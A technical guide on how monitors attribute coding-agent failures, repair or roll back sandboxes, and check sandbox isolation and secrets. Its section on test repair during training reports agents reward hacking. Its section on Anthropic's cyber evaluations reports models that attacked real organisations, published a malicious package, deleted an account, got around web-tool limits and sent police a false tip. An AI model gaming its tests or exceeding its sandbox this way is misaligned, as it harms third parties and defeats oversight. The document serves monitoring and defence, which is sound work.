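A successful rerun in a new sandbox is also weaker evidence that the old one was broken than it seems, because the agent might have succeeded there on a second try. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus collected 60,000 runs for *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* and found that a benchmark score based on one run per task varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, depending on which run they picked.

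### What a model can learn from the trace

A language model can read the trace and look for signs that no fixed rule covers. Zhao and colleagues tested this in a study of 1,794 Terminal-Bench runs, 1,184 of which had failed. The runs came from seven models, mostly from 2025, in three harnesses. Claude Opus 4.6 drafted an analysis of each failure, and two people then checked the whole run and decided what had caused the decisive error.

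The environment accounted for 9.4% of these errors, including 0.6% that fitted no category. The agent misused information it already had in 57.9% of cases, for instance by acting on an unchecked assumption, and lacked the knowledge or ability in 32.8%.

For the monitoring test, Claude Sonnet 4.6 read only the first part of a run, without the outcome, and judged whether the run was already beyond recovery. The test used 2,659 such excerpts from 300 failed and 300 successful runs. The monitor also saw either the task's name alone or its name and main requirements.

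| Cause of the failure | Recall with task name | Recall with requirements |
|---|---|---|
| Environment | 38% | 42% |
| False assumption | 15% | 32% |
| Lack of knowledge or ability | 12% | 30% |
| Ignored requirement | 3% | 22% |
| All failures | 18.2% | 28.8% |

Environment errors were the easiest for the monitor to notice because they tend to produce error messages, and knowing the requirements hardly helped it find them. It still missed more than half. Its precision was 82% in a sample where half the runs had failed, and would be lower where failures are rare. The monitor only had to recognise that a run was lost, not name the cause, so these figures don't measure how well it identifies causes.

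### Tests that reject correct work

Faulty tasks are hard to detect from inside a sandbox because every command may work as it should. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) distinguishes a grader that fails to run properly on the submitted code from one that runs perfectly but applies the wrong standard.

In 44 SWE-bench Pro runs, Dan and colleagues found that the grader could not install its hidden tests because the agent had edited a file that the tests also changed. In another task, the instructions told agents to fall back on an application's directory name, so two agents reported "Sample.app". The hidden test required "Sample", but the instructions never mentioned dropping the ".app" extension.

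To find such tasks, one language model compared the instructions with the tests and the reference patch. Another read the traces, patches and grader logs from four agent set-ups and attributed each failure to the agent or the task. The second audit flagged 39 tasks that the first had missed, because some faults appear only when a strong agent submits sensible work and gets a failing grade. Engineers checked all 200 tasks flagged by the two audits and rejected the flags on 45 of them.

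Over the whole revision, including the earlier automated checks and a final review of the full set, the team repaired 391 of the 731 tasks and discarded 89.

| Main defect | Tasks repaired or discarded | Possible effect |
|---|---|---|
| Grader or environment | 247 | The score doesn't depend on the solution |
| Requirement missing from the instructions | 141 | Correct work fails |
| Instructions contradict the tests | 15 | Correct work fails |
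| Tests too weak | 34 | Wrong work passes |
| Instructions give away the solution | 22 | The task is too easy |
| Other | 21 | – |

These 480 tasks are two-thirds of the benchmark, but not all of them necessarily gave wrong verdicts. For 223 tasks, the only specific change was to the grading files, for example to run only the relevant tests instead of the project's whole suite. Some earlier results still need rechecking. Kaddour and colleagues measured how overconfident agents are about their patches using 100 tasks from the original SWE-bench Pro, so some patches they counted as failures may have been correct.

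The audit of Terminal-Bench 2.0 found faults in 28 of 89 tasks, even though people and models had reviewed the tasks before release. Of the faulty tasks, 57% had instructions that didn't match their tests. In 43%, something outside the benchmark, such as a package version or a website, had changed since release, and 29% had environment problems such as overly tight resource limits. Some tasks had more than one fault. The Terminal-Bench (2026) release note counts nine tasks with changed dependencies, while the later paper counts 12.

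Buchanan and colleagues then ran 19 agents on the old and repaired versions. An agent's score changed by up to 12 points and its rank by up to three places, though the overall order stayed much the same. On five tasks, agents succeeded at most 15% of the time before the repair and more than half the time after it. They had often written valid solutions that the tests rejected.

The auditing models worked well as a first filter. Measured against the final list of repairs, they had 71.4% recall and 57.1% precision, which corresponds to 20 correct flags out of 35. These figures are somewhat inflated because the models' flags helped create that list. Cheaper models often disagreed about which tasks were affected by outside changes, but rerunning the reference solution caught all of those faults without requiring judgment, because each one made the solution fail.

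### A procedure for attributing a failure

None of these methods is reliable alone, but a monitor can combine them. The procedure below ends in "agent", "environment" or "unknown".

1. Pause the run. Save the trace, the list of running processes, and the disk, memory and network readings, because a repair could destroy this evidence.
2. Run the health probe in the agent's sandbox and in a fresh sandbox from the same image on another machine.
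3. Compare the two results:

| Agent's sandbox | Fresh sandbox | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Fails | Fails | "Environment", if the fault can explain the failed run |
| Fails | Passes | Something changed during the run, so go to step 4 |
| Passes | Passes | There is no lasting fault that the probe can detect, so go to step 5 |
| Passes | Fails | The agent may have repaired a faulty image, so report the image and go to step 5 |

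4. Find out what changed the sandbox. If the agent's own command did it and a correct solution would not have needed that command, answer "agent". If another run or the platform did it, or if ordinary correct work would have had the same effect, answer "environment". If the records don't settle the matter, answer "unknown".
5. Look for a temporary fault at the moment the run went wrong, such as a lost connection, and check whether the tests demand something the instructions omit. If either explains the failure, answer "environment". If neither does and the trace contains a mistake that explains it, answer "agent". Otherwise answer "unknown".

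The "unknown" verdict stops a monitor from guessing. *Testing Agentic Service Systems* (2026) similarly allows a case to remain contested, instead of counting for or against the agent, if two systems disagree about whether a shipment took place. Some uncertainty is unavoidable for coding agents because an agent can run any code inside the sandbox and can therefore cause nearly every failure that the infrastructure can. *Explore More, Drift Less* acknowledges that its rule for separating agent failures from infrastructure failures is a heuristic.

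### The procedure applied to the full-disk run

In the full-disk run on the night with 200 agents, every command that writes to the disk has failed since about midnight with "No space left on device", although the heartbeat looks normal. The monitor pauses the run and tries to write a small file. The write fails in the agent's sandbox but works in a fresh one on another machine, so the monitor goes to step 4.

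Suppose the agent's own files take up 6 GB, about the same as in the other 199 sandboxes, and old images that nobody removed fill the rest of the disk, which the sandbox shares with other teams' work. The verdict is then "environment". The team that trained KAT-Coder had a similar problem. At busy times, images filled its machines' disks to about 95% and caused timeouts that spoiled 6% to 7% of all training runs. When the team began removing unneeded images earlier, the share of spoiled runs fell below 1%.

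Other evidence could change the verdict. If the disk contained a huge recording of one command's output, as in DeepSeek's case, and the trace showed that the agent had started that command for no good reason, the verdict would be "agent", although the platform should still have limited the recording's size. If the files came from a normal build that any correct solution would need, the verdict would again be "environment", because the disk was too small. If an automatic clean-up had deleted the files before the monitor could list them, the verdict would be "unknown".

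The verdict covers only the failure. The agent may have changed correct code after midnight in response to misleading errors, so whoever repairs the sandbox also has to check its edits from that period.

### Neither a pass nor a failure

Suppose 170 of 200 runs succeed, 20 fail because of the agent and 10 fail because of the environment. Counting the 10 environment failures as failures gives a success rate of 85%, which penalizes the agent for faults it did not cause. If they count as passes, the rate is 90%, which includes tasks the agent did not complete. Leaving them out gives 170 of 190, or 89.5%.

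Leaving them out is usually fairest, but the team must still report how many there were, because the ten tasks remain unfinished and a rising number of faults is a reason to repair the platform. The exclusions can also distort the result, since an agent that runs heavy test suites will hit memory limits more often than one that hardly tests, and the score may then omit its hardest runs. The team can show how much this might matter by also reporting the range from 85% to 90%.

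In the study by Zhao and colleagues, 1,197 of 5,040 planned runs ended abnormally or never finished, mainly because of the infrastructure or the harness. The researchers excluded these runs because they were studying agent behaviour. Their figure of 9.4% for environment errors therefore covers only runs that finished normally, and the environment probably caused a much larger share of all problems.

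False failures do more damage when a developer uses the results to train a model. A training system can retry or drop a lost session, but it treats a wrong score of zero as a real result. *Avalon-M1* points out that these zeros are more likely after certain behaviour, so they bias what the model learns. If running the full test suite often crashes the sandbox, for example, training may teach the model to test less.

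*ClawGym II* (2026) describes a training system that discards runs with an explicit sandbox failure, such as a sandbox that never started. That rule would miss a silent fault like the one the KAT-Coder team found, in which a wrong system setting gave the grader bad information and corrupted its verdict on 6% to 7% of samples. The team had first blamed its learning algorithm for the poor training results and spent considerable effort adjusting it. An audit of sampled runs then showed that about 16% had at least one sandbox failure. Repairs brought the rate of wrong sandbox feedback below 2%, and training collapses became about a tenth as common.

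*Explore More, Drift Less* excludes runs with environment faults before computing any scores. Before the researchers stabilised their servers, training runs levelled off at a score of about 47 on a test of agents that operate everyday apps. Afterwards, comparable runs reached 73 to 74. The researchers can't tell how much of the gain came from removing false failures and how much from losing fewer runs. They also didn't record how many runs they excluded, which they acknowledge as a gap, so nobody can check whether the exclusions raised the agent's score.

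Some teams rerun the affected tasks. When Dan and colleagues compared harnesses, they repeated any attempt that timed out or that the infrastructure killed, unless it had already passed. They allowed one repeat, with fewer runs in parallel, and applied the same rule to every harness. A fixed rule matters because a team that reruns only the failures it finds suspicious will raise its favourite agent's score by chance alone.

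### How often the environment is to blame

The published rates differ partly because the studies counted different things.

| Source | What the researchers counted | Share |
|---|---|---|
| *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* | Early training runs with at least one sandbox failure | 16% |
| Anthropic | Tasks with infrastructure errors under strict limits | 5.8% |
| Zhao and colleagues | Failed runs whose decisive error came from the environment | 9.4% |
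| *ProbeAgent* | Failures that came from the harness | 3.1% |

The share of failures that come from the environment also depends on how good the agent is. Let *e* be the share of runs in which an environment fault causes a failure, and *a* the share of the remaining runs in which the agent fails by itself. Then the environment's share of all failures is

*e*/(*e* + (1 − *e*) · *a*).

Suppose environment faults ruin 5% of runs. If the agent fails half of the remaining runs, the environment causes about 10% of all failures. If the agent fails only 1% of the remaining runs, the environment causes about 84% of all failures, even though environment faults are no more common.

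The agents that Zhao and colleagues studied failed about two-thirds of their runs, so it isn't surprising that the agents themselves caused most of the failures. Claude Opus 5 solved 99.4% of tasks on the repaired SWE-bench Pro. When an agent that strong fails at routine work, a monitor should check the sandbox and the tests before attributing the failure to the agent.

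## Repairing or replacing a faulty sandbox

Once a monitor has traced a failure to the sandbox, it can rerun the failed command, restore the sandbox to a checkpoint (a saved state), repair it in place or replace it. These responses fix different faults and preserve different parts of the agent's work.

| Response | Keeps | Loses | Cures | Leaves or repeats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retry | All files and running programs | Only time, unless the command takes effect twice | Brief faults, such as a dropped connection | Lasting faults, such as a missing package |
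| Roll back | Work up to the checkpoint | All later work | Damage since the checkpoint | Faults saved in the checkpoint or located outside the sandbox |
| Repair in place | Files and running programs | Certainty about what state the sandbox is in | Faults with a known cause | Damage that nobody has noticed |
| Replace | The original image and any files copied out first | Running programs and all other edits | Damage to one sandbox or its machine | Faults in the image |

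### Four ways to rescue the full-disk run

On the night with 200 agents, old images filled a disk that one agent's sandbox shared with other teams' work. Suppose the last checkpoint was at 11 p.m. and the agent then edited 12 files correctly before the disk filled at midnight. It has not committed those edits to version control, so they exist only in this sandbox. After the disk filled, the agent tried to edit three more files, but the writes failed and left those files empty, as can happen when a program clears a file before writing the new version.

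Retrying does not help because the disk is still full, and each new attempt to edit a file may empty another one. Rolling back to 11 p.m. would restore the three empty files but lose the edits to the other 12. It would also leave the old images on the disk, so the next build would fail too.

An in-place repair would delete the old images and keep the 12 edited files. The monitor would still have to recover the three empty files from version control. It may also lack information about whether another team needs the images.

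A replacement on another machine would have enough space, but it would start from the original image, without any of the agent's edits. The monitor can still read files on a full disk, so it can first copy the 12 files to the new machine, including any that version control doesn't track yet. Replacement is then the best of the four options, because the agent loses only its running programs and the platform's owners can decide what to delete from the old disk.

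### Snapshots before risky commands

Rolling back loses less work if the checkpoint is recent. *Fault-Tolerant Sandboxing for AI Coding Agents* (Yan, 2025) describes a sandbox that takes a snapshot before each risky command. The idea comes from database transactions, in which either every change in a group takes effect or none does.

1. The sandbox classifies the command as safe, forbidden or uncertain. Listing files is safe, erasing the whole disk is forbidden, and installing a package is uncertain.
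2. It runs safe commands directly and refuses forbidden ones.
3. Before an uncertain command, it copies the workspace.
4. It runs the command and looks at the exit code. If the code is 0, it deletes the copy. Otherwise it restores the copy.

The prototype handled all 80 test attempts correctly, including 20 failures that it rolled back. Installing a package took 6.51 seconds instead of 4.69, mainly because the sandbox had to copy 250 MB. Yan reports an overhead of 14.5%, but those times work out to 39%.

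The exit code does not reliably show when a rollback is needed. A test run that finds a bug returns a non-zero code even though the sandbox is fine, and the rollback would then delete any logs the tests wrote to the workspace. A command that deletes the wrong folder can return 0, and the sandbox would then discard the snapshot that could have restored the folder. Keeping several recent snapshots would help, but they take up space, and on a full disk even the first snapshot would fail.

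Saving only what has changed is much faster. Dong, Du and colleagues (2026) found in *DeltaBox* that an average step in a coding run changed about 0.005% of the file data and 12% of the memory of running programs. Their system saves a checkpoint in about 11 milliseconds and restores one in about 2, compared with roughly 1,070 and 425 for E2B, an existing sandbox system.

DeltaBox restores files and running programs together. Some harnesses use the version-control system Git to reset only the files, so a running program may still hold data from files that no longer exist. Without a saved copy of the running programs, a harness has to restart them and repeat the agent's earlier actions. In one such set-up that Dong and colleagues measured, a restore took 14.2 seconds, and copying files took only 4% of that time.

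### Repairing the script that builds a sandbox

If a sandbox lacks a package, a monitor can install it there, but the next sandbox from the same image will lack it too. Changing the script that sets up the sandbox is a more lasting repair. Li, Lu and colleagues published two systems for this in 2026, both called HerAgent.

*HerAgent* (Li, Lu and colleagues, February 2026) describes a system that writes one script for the whole set-up and runs it in a container. When the script fails, a language model reads the error, proposes a command to fix it and merges that command into the script, which then runs again. Once the script works, the system tries commands that install the project, test it and run its main program. If any of these fail, the system repairs the script and runs it again.

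On a benchmark of 50 projects in 14 programming languages, the system got 41 to the testing level, while an earlier agent had set up 33. On 122 Python projects, it got 110 to that level, against 109 for the best earlier agent. But it used GPT-5, and the earlier agents were tested with older models, so the better model may explain much of the improvement.

The three levels are also fairly easy to reach. Each requires only one successful command, and at the testing level that command may do no more than print a program's version number. Of the 110 Python projects that reached the testing level, only 55 could run their main program. A monitor that accepted a repair at the testing level might therefore return an agent to a sandbox that still couldn't run the project.

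### Checkpoints between blocks of set-up

The cause of a failure may come many steps before the first error. In one example, an agent setting up the data platform DataHub installed version 17 of Node, which runs JavaScript programs. The installation succeeded, but that version was incompatible with the project's web interface. The error appeared only seven steps later. Undoing the last command would leave the wrong version installed, while starting again would discard the steps that had worked.

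The November system, from a second paper called *HerAgent* by Li, Lu and colleagues (2026), handles this by dividing the set-up into blocks:

1. The agent reads the project's files and plans the blocks, such as system packages, the programming language, the project's dependencies and test tools. It writes a script and a check for each.
2. It runs a block and its check, and saves a checkpoint if both succeed.
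3. If the block fails, the agent tries a fix in the running container and adds any fix that works to the block's script.
4. It returns to the checkpoint before the block and runs the corrected script from there. It accepts the repair only if this succeeds.
5. If the cause seems to lie in an earlier block, the agent returns to the checkpoint before that block and makes the repair there.
6. At the end, it runs all the blocks in a clean container.

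The researchers tested HerAgent on 54 of SetupBench's 93 tasks, those that involve setting up a software project, in seven programming languages. HerAgent succeeded on 70.4% at $0.12 per task, while the general coding agent OpenHands, using the same model, GPT-4.1, succeeded on 46.3% at $2.20 per task. HerAgent's figure counts a project as a success if any of three attempts worked. The individual attempts succeeded on 48.1%, 63.0% and 64.8% of projects, so its advantage would be smaller in a comparison of single attempts. Against Repo2Run, an agent built for Python projects, HerAgent led by only 87.1% to 86.0%.

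With the newer GPT-5.4, HerAgent reached 90.7% on the same 54 tasks. The researchers then changed how it handled failures:

| Method | Finished the set-up | Passed the benchmark's own check |
|---|---|---|
| Full HerAgent | 96.3% | 90.7% |
| Rewrite the whole failed block | 96.3% | 74.1% |
| Work command by command and undo failed ones | 70.4% | 53.7% |
| Rewrite the whole script | 55.6% | 46.3% |
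| Repair the running container but not the script | 66.7% | 25.9% |

In the last row, many repairs worked only in the container where the agent had made them. Similarly, if a monitor fixed one of 200 sandboxes by hand, a new one started from the unchanged image would still have the fault.

HerAgent went back to an earlier block in only 20 cases across four benchmarks, and 14 of them ended in success. Going back took an average of 10 to 38 minutes on three of the benchmarks, while a repair within one block took less than five, so trying the local repair first makes sense. The researchers left full disks and network failures out of their analysis of why runs failed, so it offers little evidence about faults of that kind.

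### DeepSeek's recovery design

DeepSeek's platform has to preserve working sandboxes when the training job that uses them stops. DeepSeek often interrupts these jobs to free up GPUs for other work, sometimes when agents are halfway through their tasks.

In the early design, the program that ran the agent was part of the training job. An interruption ended that program but left the agent's sandbox intact. When the job restarted, the system reused the logged results of commands that had finished instead of running them again. Since DeepSeek-V4.1, the program that runs the agent has had its own container, away from the GPUs, so a restarted job only has to reconnect to it.

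While a job is stopped, the platform frees the memory used by its sandboxes. It freezes ordinary containers and moves their memory to disk. It saves the memory and running programs of small virtual machines in snapshots, shuts the machines down and restores them at the next request.

An agent can also save the changes on a sandbox's disk and use them to start new sandboxes. This combines rollback with replacement, but it also copies any faults. If the agent has broken a system library, every new sandbox will contain the broken version. DeepSeek therefore runs quality checks on environments that agents build. Huang and colleagues give no success rates or recovery times for any of this, because their evaluation covered other parts of the platform.

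### Repairing tasks while training runs

In training, the faulty part may be the tests that grade an agent's work. If the tests accept a shortcut, the agent earns full marks without solving the task, which researchers call *reward hacking*, and training then makes the shortcut more common. Lu, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Online Environment Repair for Coding Agents*, had a language model repair such tasks during training:

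1. The system grades each solution with the current tests. It doesn't lower the grade of a suspicious solution, since a penalty could teach the agent to hide its shortcuts.
2. Automatic checks examine the solutions that passed, for example by looking for changes to protected files or running the code again in a clean copy.
3. If a solution looks suspicious, the repair model proposes a change to the task's environment, with up to three tries.
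4. The system accepts the change only if the task description and graded tests remain intact, the suspicious solution now fails, and known good solutions still pass.
5. Later training uses the repaired version, and the system tries the same change on similar tasks.

The table compares this with other defences on 256 training tasks. The last column gives the share of 120 new tasks that the trained agent genuinely solved in at least one of eight tries.

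| Defence | Training attempts that cheated | New tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.9% | 21.7% |
| Repair each task before training | 37.2% | 20.8% |
| Repair before training and spread the changes | 0.05% | 41.7% |
| Give flagged solutions no marks | 0.14% | 38.3% |
| Leave flagged solutions out of training | 0.23% | 40.0% |
| Repair during training and spread the changes | 0.06% | 46.7% |

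Four of the defences almost eliminated cheating, so the main advantage of repair during training is that the agent learned to solve more tasks. It solved six more of the 120 tasks than with repair before training with spread changes, a lead that another training run might not reproduce. The experiment also used a small model with 4 billion parameters, and each attempt was a single reply rather than the long series of steps a working agent takes.

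Correct solutions triggered 448 repair jobs by mistake, but the acceptance rules blocked every proposed change. To pass these rules, a change would have had to make one correct solution fail while others still passed.

Repairing the environment late did not undo what the agent had learned. When the researchers started repairs on an agent that already cheated, cheating on the training tasks fell from 88% to zero within two training steps. But on new tasks with unrepaired tests, the agent still cheated in 86% of attempts. A milder version of this problem occurs in ordinary runs, where an agent that has spent hours in a broken sandbox may keep acting on false conclusions in its context after the repair.

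### Effects outside the sandbox

Rolling back a sandbox does not cancel a server the agent has rented or withdraw a package it has published. After the rollback, the agent may do these things again. Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested for such repeats in *ACRFence*, using Claude Code running on the model Qwen3-32B and simulated services such as a bank. When they restored the agent to a point just before a completed action, it repeated the action in all 10 trials. Without a restore, it repeated the action in none of 10 trials.

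Services often reject a second request with the same reference number to prevent duplicates. This works for ordinary programs, which resend the same request, but the restored agent wrote a new request with a new number. DeepSeek's old command log avoided duplicates by replaying a fixed history, but an agent that chooses its next action afresh may not follow it.

A restore can also bring back a one-time approval that the agent has already used. In both trials with a server that kept no list of used approvals, the agent could reuse the approval. A server that kept such a list rejected the second attempt.

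*Safe to Resume?* (2026) points out that saving more of the sandbox doesn't solve the problem, because the checkpoint still doesn't include outside services. *Planarian* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) instead reverses outside changes with *compensating actions*. Before an agent changes a database row, the system saves the old values. On a rollback, it restores them, starting with the latest change. It refuses any request it can't reverse. It also keeps the agent's history, including what the agent tried before the rollback, and adds a note about the rollback.

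In tests on system and database administration, this added 1% to 3% to completion time. The prototype can reverse changes only in SQL databases, and it assumes that nobody else is changing the same data. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) notes that when several agents' actions interleave, undoing one agent's work may require coordination with the others. Some actions, such as sending an email, cannot be reversed.

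Zheng and colleagues propose logging irreversible actions and, after a restore, having a language model compare new requests with the log. If a request means the same as an earlier one, the agent would get the recorded result instead of repeating the action. They have not built this yet. Rollback of any kind is still uncommon in research on long-running agents. The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) found it in only 27 of 435 works.

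The simplest protection for the 200 agents is that their sandboxes are supposed to have no internet access. If that holds and the agents have no outside tools, a rollback leaves no changes outside the sandbox to undo. Otherwise, before rolling anything back, the monitor should search the trace for actions the agent has taken outside the sandbox since the checkpoint.

### Repairs that hide a fault or change the task

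A monitor that deletes temporary files every time a disk fills can keep a team's agents running for months while the underlying problem gets worse. The monitor should therefore record each repair and the cause of the fault, and report any repair that keeps recurring, even if it works every time.

A repair can also remove the errors by changing the task. In the 200-agent migration, if a sandbox fails because another package is incompatible with the new version of the web framework, a repair model might reinstall the old version. The tests would pass, but the repair would have undone the migration.

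It is sometimes less clear whether a repair fixes the environment or hides a fault in the project. The February version of HerAgent got the media player mpv to run by creating missing scripts and a test media file. That is reasonable if the aim is to show that the player works, but it would hide a real fault if the project was supposed to supply those files. A monitor can reduce this risk by locking the task description, required versions and tests before the repair begins, and rejecting any repair that changes them.

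### Budgets for repairs

An agent that repairs sandboxes can get stuck in a loop like any other agent. The November version of HerAgent allows up to 20 repairs per attempt, including any made after a rollback. On its largest benchmark, failed projects averaged 7.2 repairs and successful ones 2.1, so a rising count was a warning sign there. On another benchmark, both groups averaged 1.6, so no single threshold suits every kind of project.

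Repairs should have a separate budget from the task, or repairing a broken sandbox could use up the money meant for the work. A fleet also needs a shared limit on replacements. If 200 agents use a faulty image and each monitor replaces its sandbox three times, the platform creates 600 sandboxes that all fail. Once a fresh sandbox fails its health probe, the monitors should stop making replacements from that image.

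### Checking a repair before work resumes

In the full-disk run, the monitor could check the replacement as follows:

1. Run the health probe before adding the agent's edits. A failure at this stage points to the new sandbox or its image.
2. Confirm that a deliberately broken version of the code still fails the tests. Otherwise the repair may have disabled them.
3. Copy in the 12 edited files, compare them with the saved versions, and check that the other three files are no longer empty.
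4. Build the code and run the tests. A new failure now probably comes from the edits, which may simply be unfinished.
5. Tell the agent what failed, when it failed and which files the monitor restored, so that it doesn't act on the old disk errors.

If the repair changed a set-up script, the monitor should also run that script from a clean image. It should keep the old sandbox until all checks pass, in case it missed a file.

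### Which repairs can be automatic

A repair is a good candidate for automation if the monitor can reverse it, its effects stay inside the sandbox, and a check with a known result can confirm that it worked.

| Repair | Automatic? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Retry a read-only command | Yes, a few times | It changes nothing |
| Replace a sandbox after saving the edits | Yes | The old sandbox remains available |
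| Roll back after saving the current state | Yes, if there were no outside actions | The monitor can return to the later state |
| Install a package that the project already lists | Yes, after a test from a clean image | The project specifies what it needs |
| Delete files on a shared disk | Only if the platform marks them as unused | Another team may need them |
| Reverse an outside action | Only with a tested compensating action | A mistake could affect other people |
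| Change tests or required versions | Usually not | It may change what counts as success |

Repairs that fail these conditions should wait for a person's approval. Lu and colleagues could automate some changes to tests because they had known good solutions to check the changes against. Even so, they suggest human review for tasks with incomplete descriptions, where a model can't tell from the description which behaviour the tests should require.

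## Security flaws in the workbench and in the code agents write

Security flaws often cause no errors, so a monitor has to look for them directly. For example, code can build and pass every test in a repaired sandbox that still has an open connection to the internet. Some flaws are *openings* in the workbench, such as unintended internet access, exposed credentials, excessive permissions and malicious packages. Others are *vulnerabilities* in the code that agents write, which somebody could exploit after its release.

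### Why a successful run can hide a flaw

An opening lets an agent do more than it should, so nothing fails, as in the open-network run on the night with 200 agents.

Vulnerable code can also go unnoticed. Suppose an agent adds a page to an online shop where customers can view their invoices. The test logs in as a customer, Ana, requests her invoice and checks the amount, and the page passes. But the agent's code doesn't check who owns an invoice, so another customer, Ben, can read Ana's by entering its number. No test catches this because nobody wrote one in which a customer requests someone else's invoice.

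A monitor can check the machine and its accounts for openings before the agent starts, but it has to wait until the agent has written code to look for vulnerabilities there.

### Comparing declared and actual settings

A team's configuration files specify what a sandbox may do. A monitor can test whether the sandbox actually has those limits by trying actions that should be impossible.

| Declared setting | Check | Correct result |
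|---|---|---|
| No internet access | Connect to a test server outside the network | The connection fails |
| Writing only in the project folder | Create a file in another folder | The system refuses |
| Read-only access to the code archive | Upload a harmless test branch | The archive refuses |
| Packages only from the team's own registry | Request a test package from a public site | The request fails |
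| No credentials in the sandbox | Search files and settings for keys | The search finds none |

A failed connection from the sandbox is weak evidence by itself that the sandbox is cut off from the internet, because the test server may be down. The monitor should therefore try the same connection from a machine that is allowed online. If that attempt succeeds and the sandbox's attempt fails, the sandbox is blocked on that route. The monitor should also try a numeric address from the sandbox, since a sandbox that can't look up website names may still reach the internet.

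The first test should run before the first model call, and the monitor has to repeat it because somebody may change a network rule later. With a test every ten minutes, a lasting opening would go unnoticed for about ten minutes at most. Monitoring 200 sandboxes for ten hours would take 12,000 tests, but each is one short network request and needs no language model.

**Secret scanning** is a search for passwords and access keys in places where they don't belong. Many keys have a fixed beginning that a simple rule can match. For others, a scanner looks for long strings that seem random, which it can measure with Shannon entropy:

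*H* = −Σ *p*ᵢ log₂ *p*ᵢ

Here *p*ᵢ is the share of the string made up of character *i*. The string "aaaaaaaa" has an entropy of 0 bits per character, and a string that uses 16 different characters equally often has 4. Git's identifiers for saved versions of code also come close to 4 bits, so they cause false alarms. The scanner can check whether a key still works if the service that issued it allows this.

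Traces need scanning too, because an agent may print its settings while debugging and so copy a key into the trace. If the scanner finds a working key, the team has to cancel it and issue a new one, even if they delete the text, because somebody may already have copied it.

METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, gives two examples from its own systems. In March 2026, attackers stole a key for using public models and spent a substantial amount of METR's credit. In May, attackers probing its systems tried and failed to get internal data through an access point that METR had exposed by accident. METR regards both as near misses.

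**Outbound-traffic logs** record which sandbox contacted which address, when, and how much data it sent. The monitor compares them with a list of permitted addresses. The logs can reveal a route that the connection test didn't try, but only after something has used it. The platform should collect them outside the sandbox so that the agent can't alter them. They are less useful when an agent misuses a permitted address, because the destination looks normal.

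### Anthropic's unsealed test environments

In 2026, Anthropic discovered that some of its models had internet access in environments it had believed were sealed. The models were doing *capture-the-flag* exercises, in which a model must break into a fictional target and find a hidden piece of text. Anthropic uses these exercises to measure how well its models can carry out cyberattacks. The environments came from Irregular, a company that tests the security skills of AI models.

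Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that some models left a cybersecurity exercise and attacked real organisations. The prompts told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but the models had access because of a misunderstanding between two companies. The prompts also set no limits on where a model could look for hidden text.

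| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| January | An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 attacks a third party, and nobody notices |
| April | The earliest of the other incidents takes place |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses that its models broke out of a test environment |
| 23 July | Anthropic starts reviewing its own runs and stops all cyber evaluations |
| 24 July | It identifies three incidents |
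| 27 July | It notifies Irregular and the three organisations |
| 30 July | It publishes the three incidents |
| August | It finds the January incident |
| 9 September | It publishes the fourth incident and a much larger scan |
| 9 October | It reports a set of milder cases |

Claude Opus 4.7 mistook a real company for a fictional one with nearly the same name and attacked its systems in four runs. In the run Anthropic studied most closely, the model also downloaded users' data and deleted an account. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed the package before PyPI removed it less than an hour later. The model then got into the database of a security company. An internal research model broke into another company's application, but stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

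The January incident began when the model accidentally made the exercise's target unreachable, which left the task impossible. It tried to abort, but a mistake in the harness configuration prevented this, and seven later attempts to give up also failed. The model kept searching and broke into an unrelated third party's system. A monitor that detected the unreachable target or the failed attempts to stop could have ended the run before the break-in.

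The earliest of the first three incidents went unnoticed for about three months, and the January incident for about seven. The two affected organisations that Anthropic had reached by the end of July had not detected the attacks either. The runs involved 10 to 34 hours of active work, so a live monitor would have had plenty of time to act.

Anthropic describes two weaknesses in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026): it had relied largely on the environment's configuration to contain the models, and for most evaluations it ran automated reviews on only a sample of the transcripts, after the runs had ended. Irregular says it gave the models internet access unintentionally, according to CyberScoop's *Irregular says ‘human oversight’ responsible for AI sandbox escape incidents*.

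In July, Anthropic said the incidents were closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models, but it revised that view in September. When researchers showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the tool outputs from its run one at a time, the copies classified 79% of them as coming from real systems. During the run, the model had clearly recognised such evidence only three times, and it kept treating the internet as part of the simulation. Anthropic still believes none of the four incidents would have happened in a properly isolated environment.

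### The scans of 141,000 and 481 million transcripts

The first scan covered 141,006 runs in which Anthropic believed that Claude could have obtained internet access. To save time, the researchers used an AI agent to search the records. The search missed a set of transcripts from runs that also had internet access. Anthropic noticed the omission only in August, while collecting material for an outside review by METR. Scanning those transcripts revealed the January incident.

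Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including training runs, logs of sub-agents and many evaluations that had nothing to do with security. It worked in two stages:

1. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as public network addresses and web addresses. It flagged 9.2 million transcripts, or 1.9% of the total.
2. Claude reviewed the flagged transcripts.

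The second scan found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or greater severity. The cheap first stage left Claude only about one transcript in 52 to review. But the scan could miss a run that used the internet without leaving an address in the transcript, so network logs would have been a useful independent check.

Finding four known incidents is a small test of the scan. A scan with a 50% chance of catching each incident would catch all four about 6% of the time. The researchers also knew about these four when they began the wider search, so the result is weaker evidence that the scan would catch other kinds of incidents.

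Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) reports milder cases from evaluations and everyday work. Claude ran commands on a server through a software flaw, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, reached data behind an access restriction, and used link-shortening services to get around limits in its web tool. Some cases involved US government websites. According to Europa Press' *Anthropic desconecta de internet sus evaluaciones de IA* (2026), one model sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. Anthropic found that many of the tasks were ambiguous or impossible to complete.

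### What a connection test would have caught

In the Opus 4.7 incident, the model's container had direct internet access that it should not have had. Irregular or Anthropic could have discovered this with a connection test that takes seconds, and stopped the evaluation before the model took its first step. The problem was eventually found in a review of 141,006 runs.

Mythos 5 reached the internet only after it had found credentials inside the exercise, so a test for internet access from its starting machine might have missed this route. To find it, the testers would have had to try from every machine the model could reach, using every credential they had placed in the exercise. Anthropic similarly concludes that checking all routes to the internet beforehand would have helped reveal the problem.

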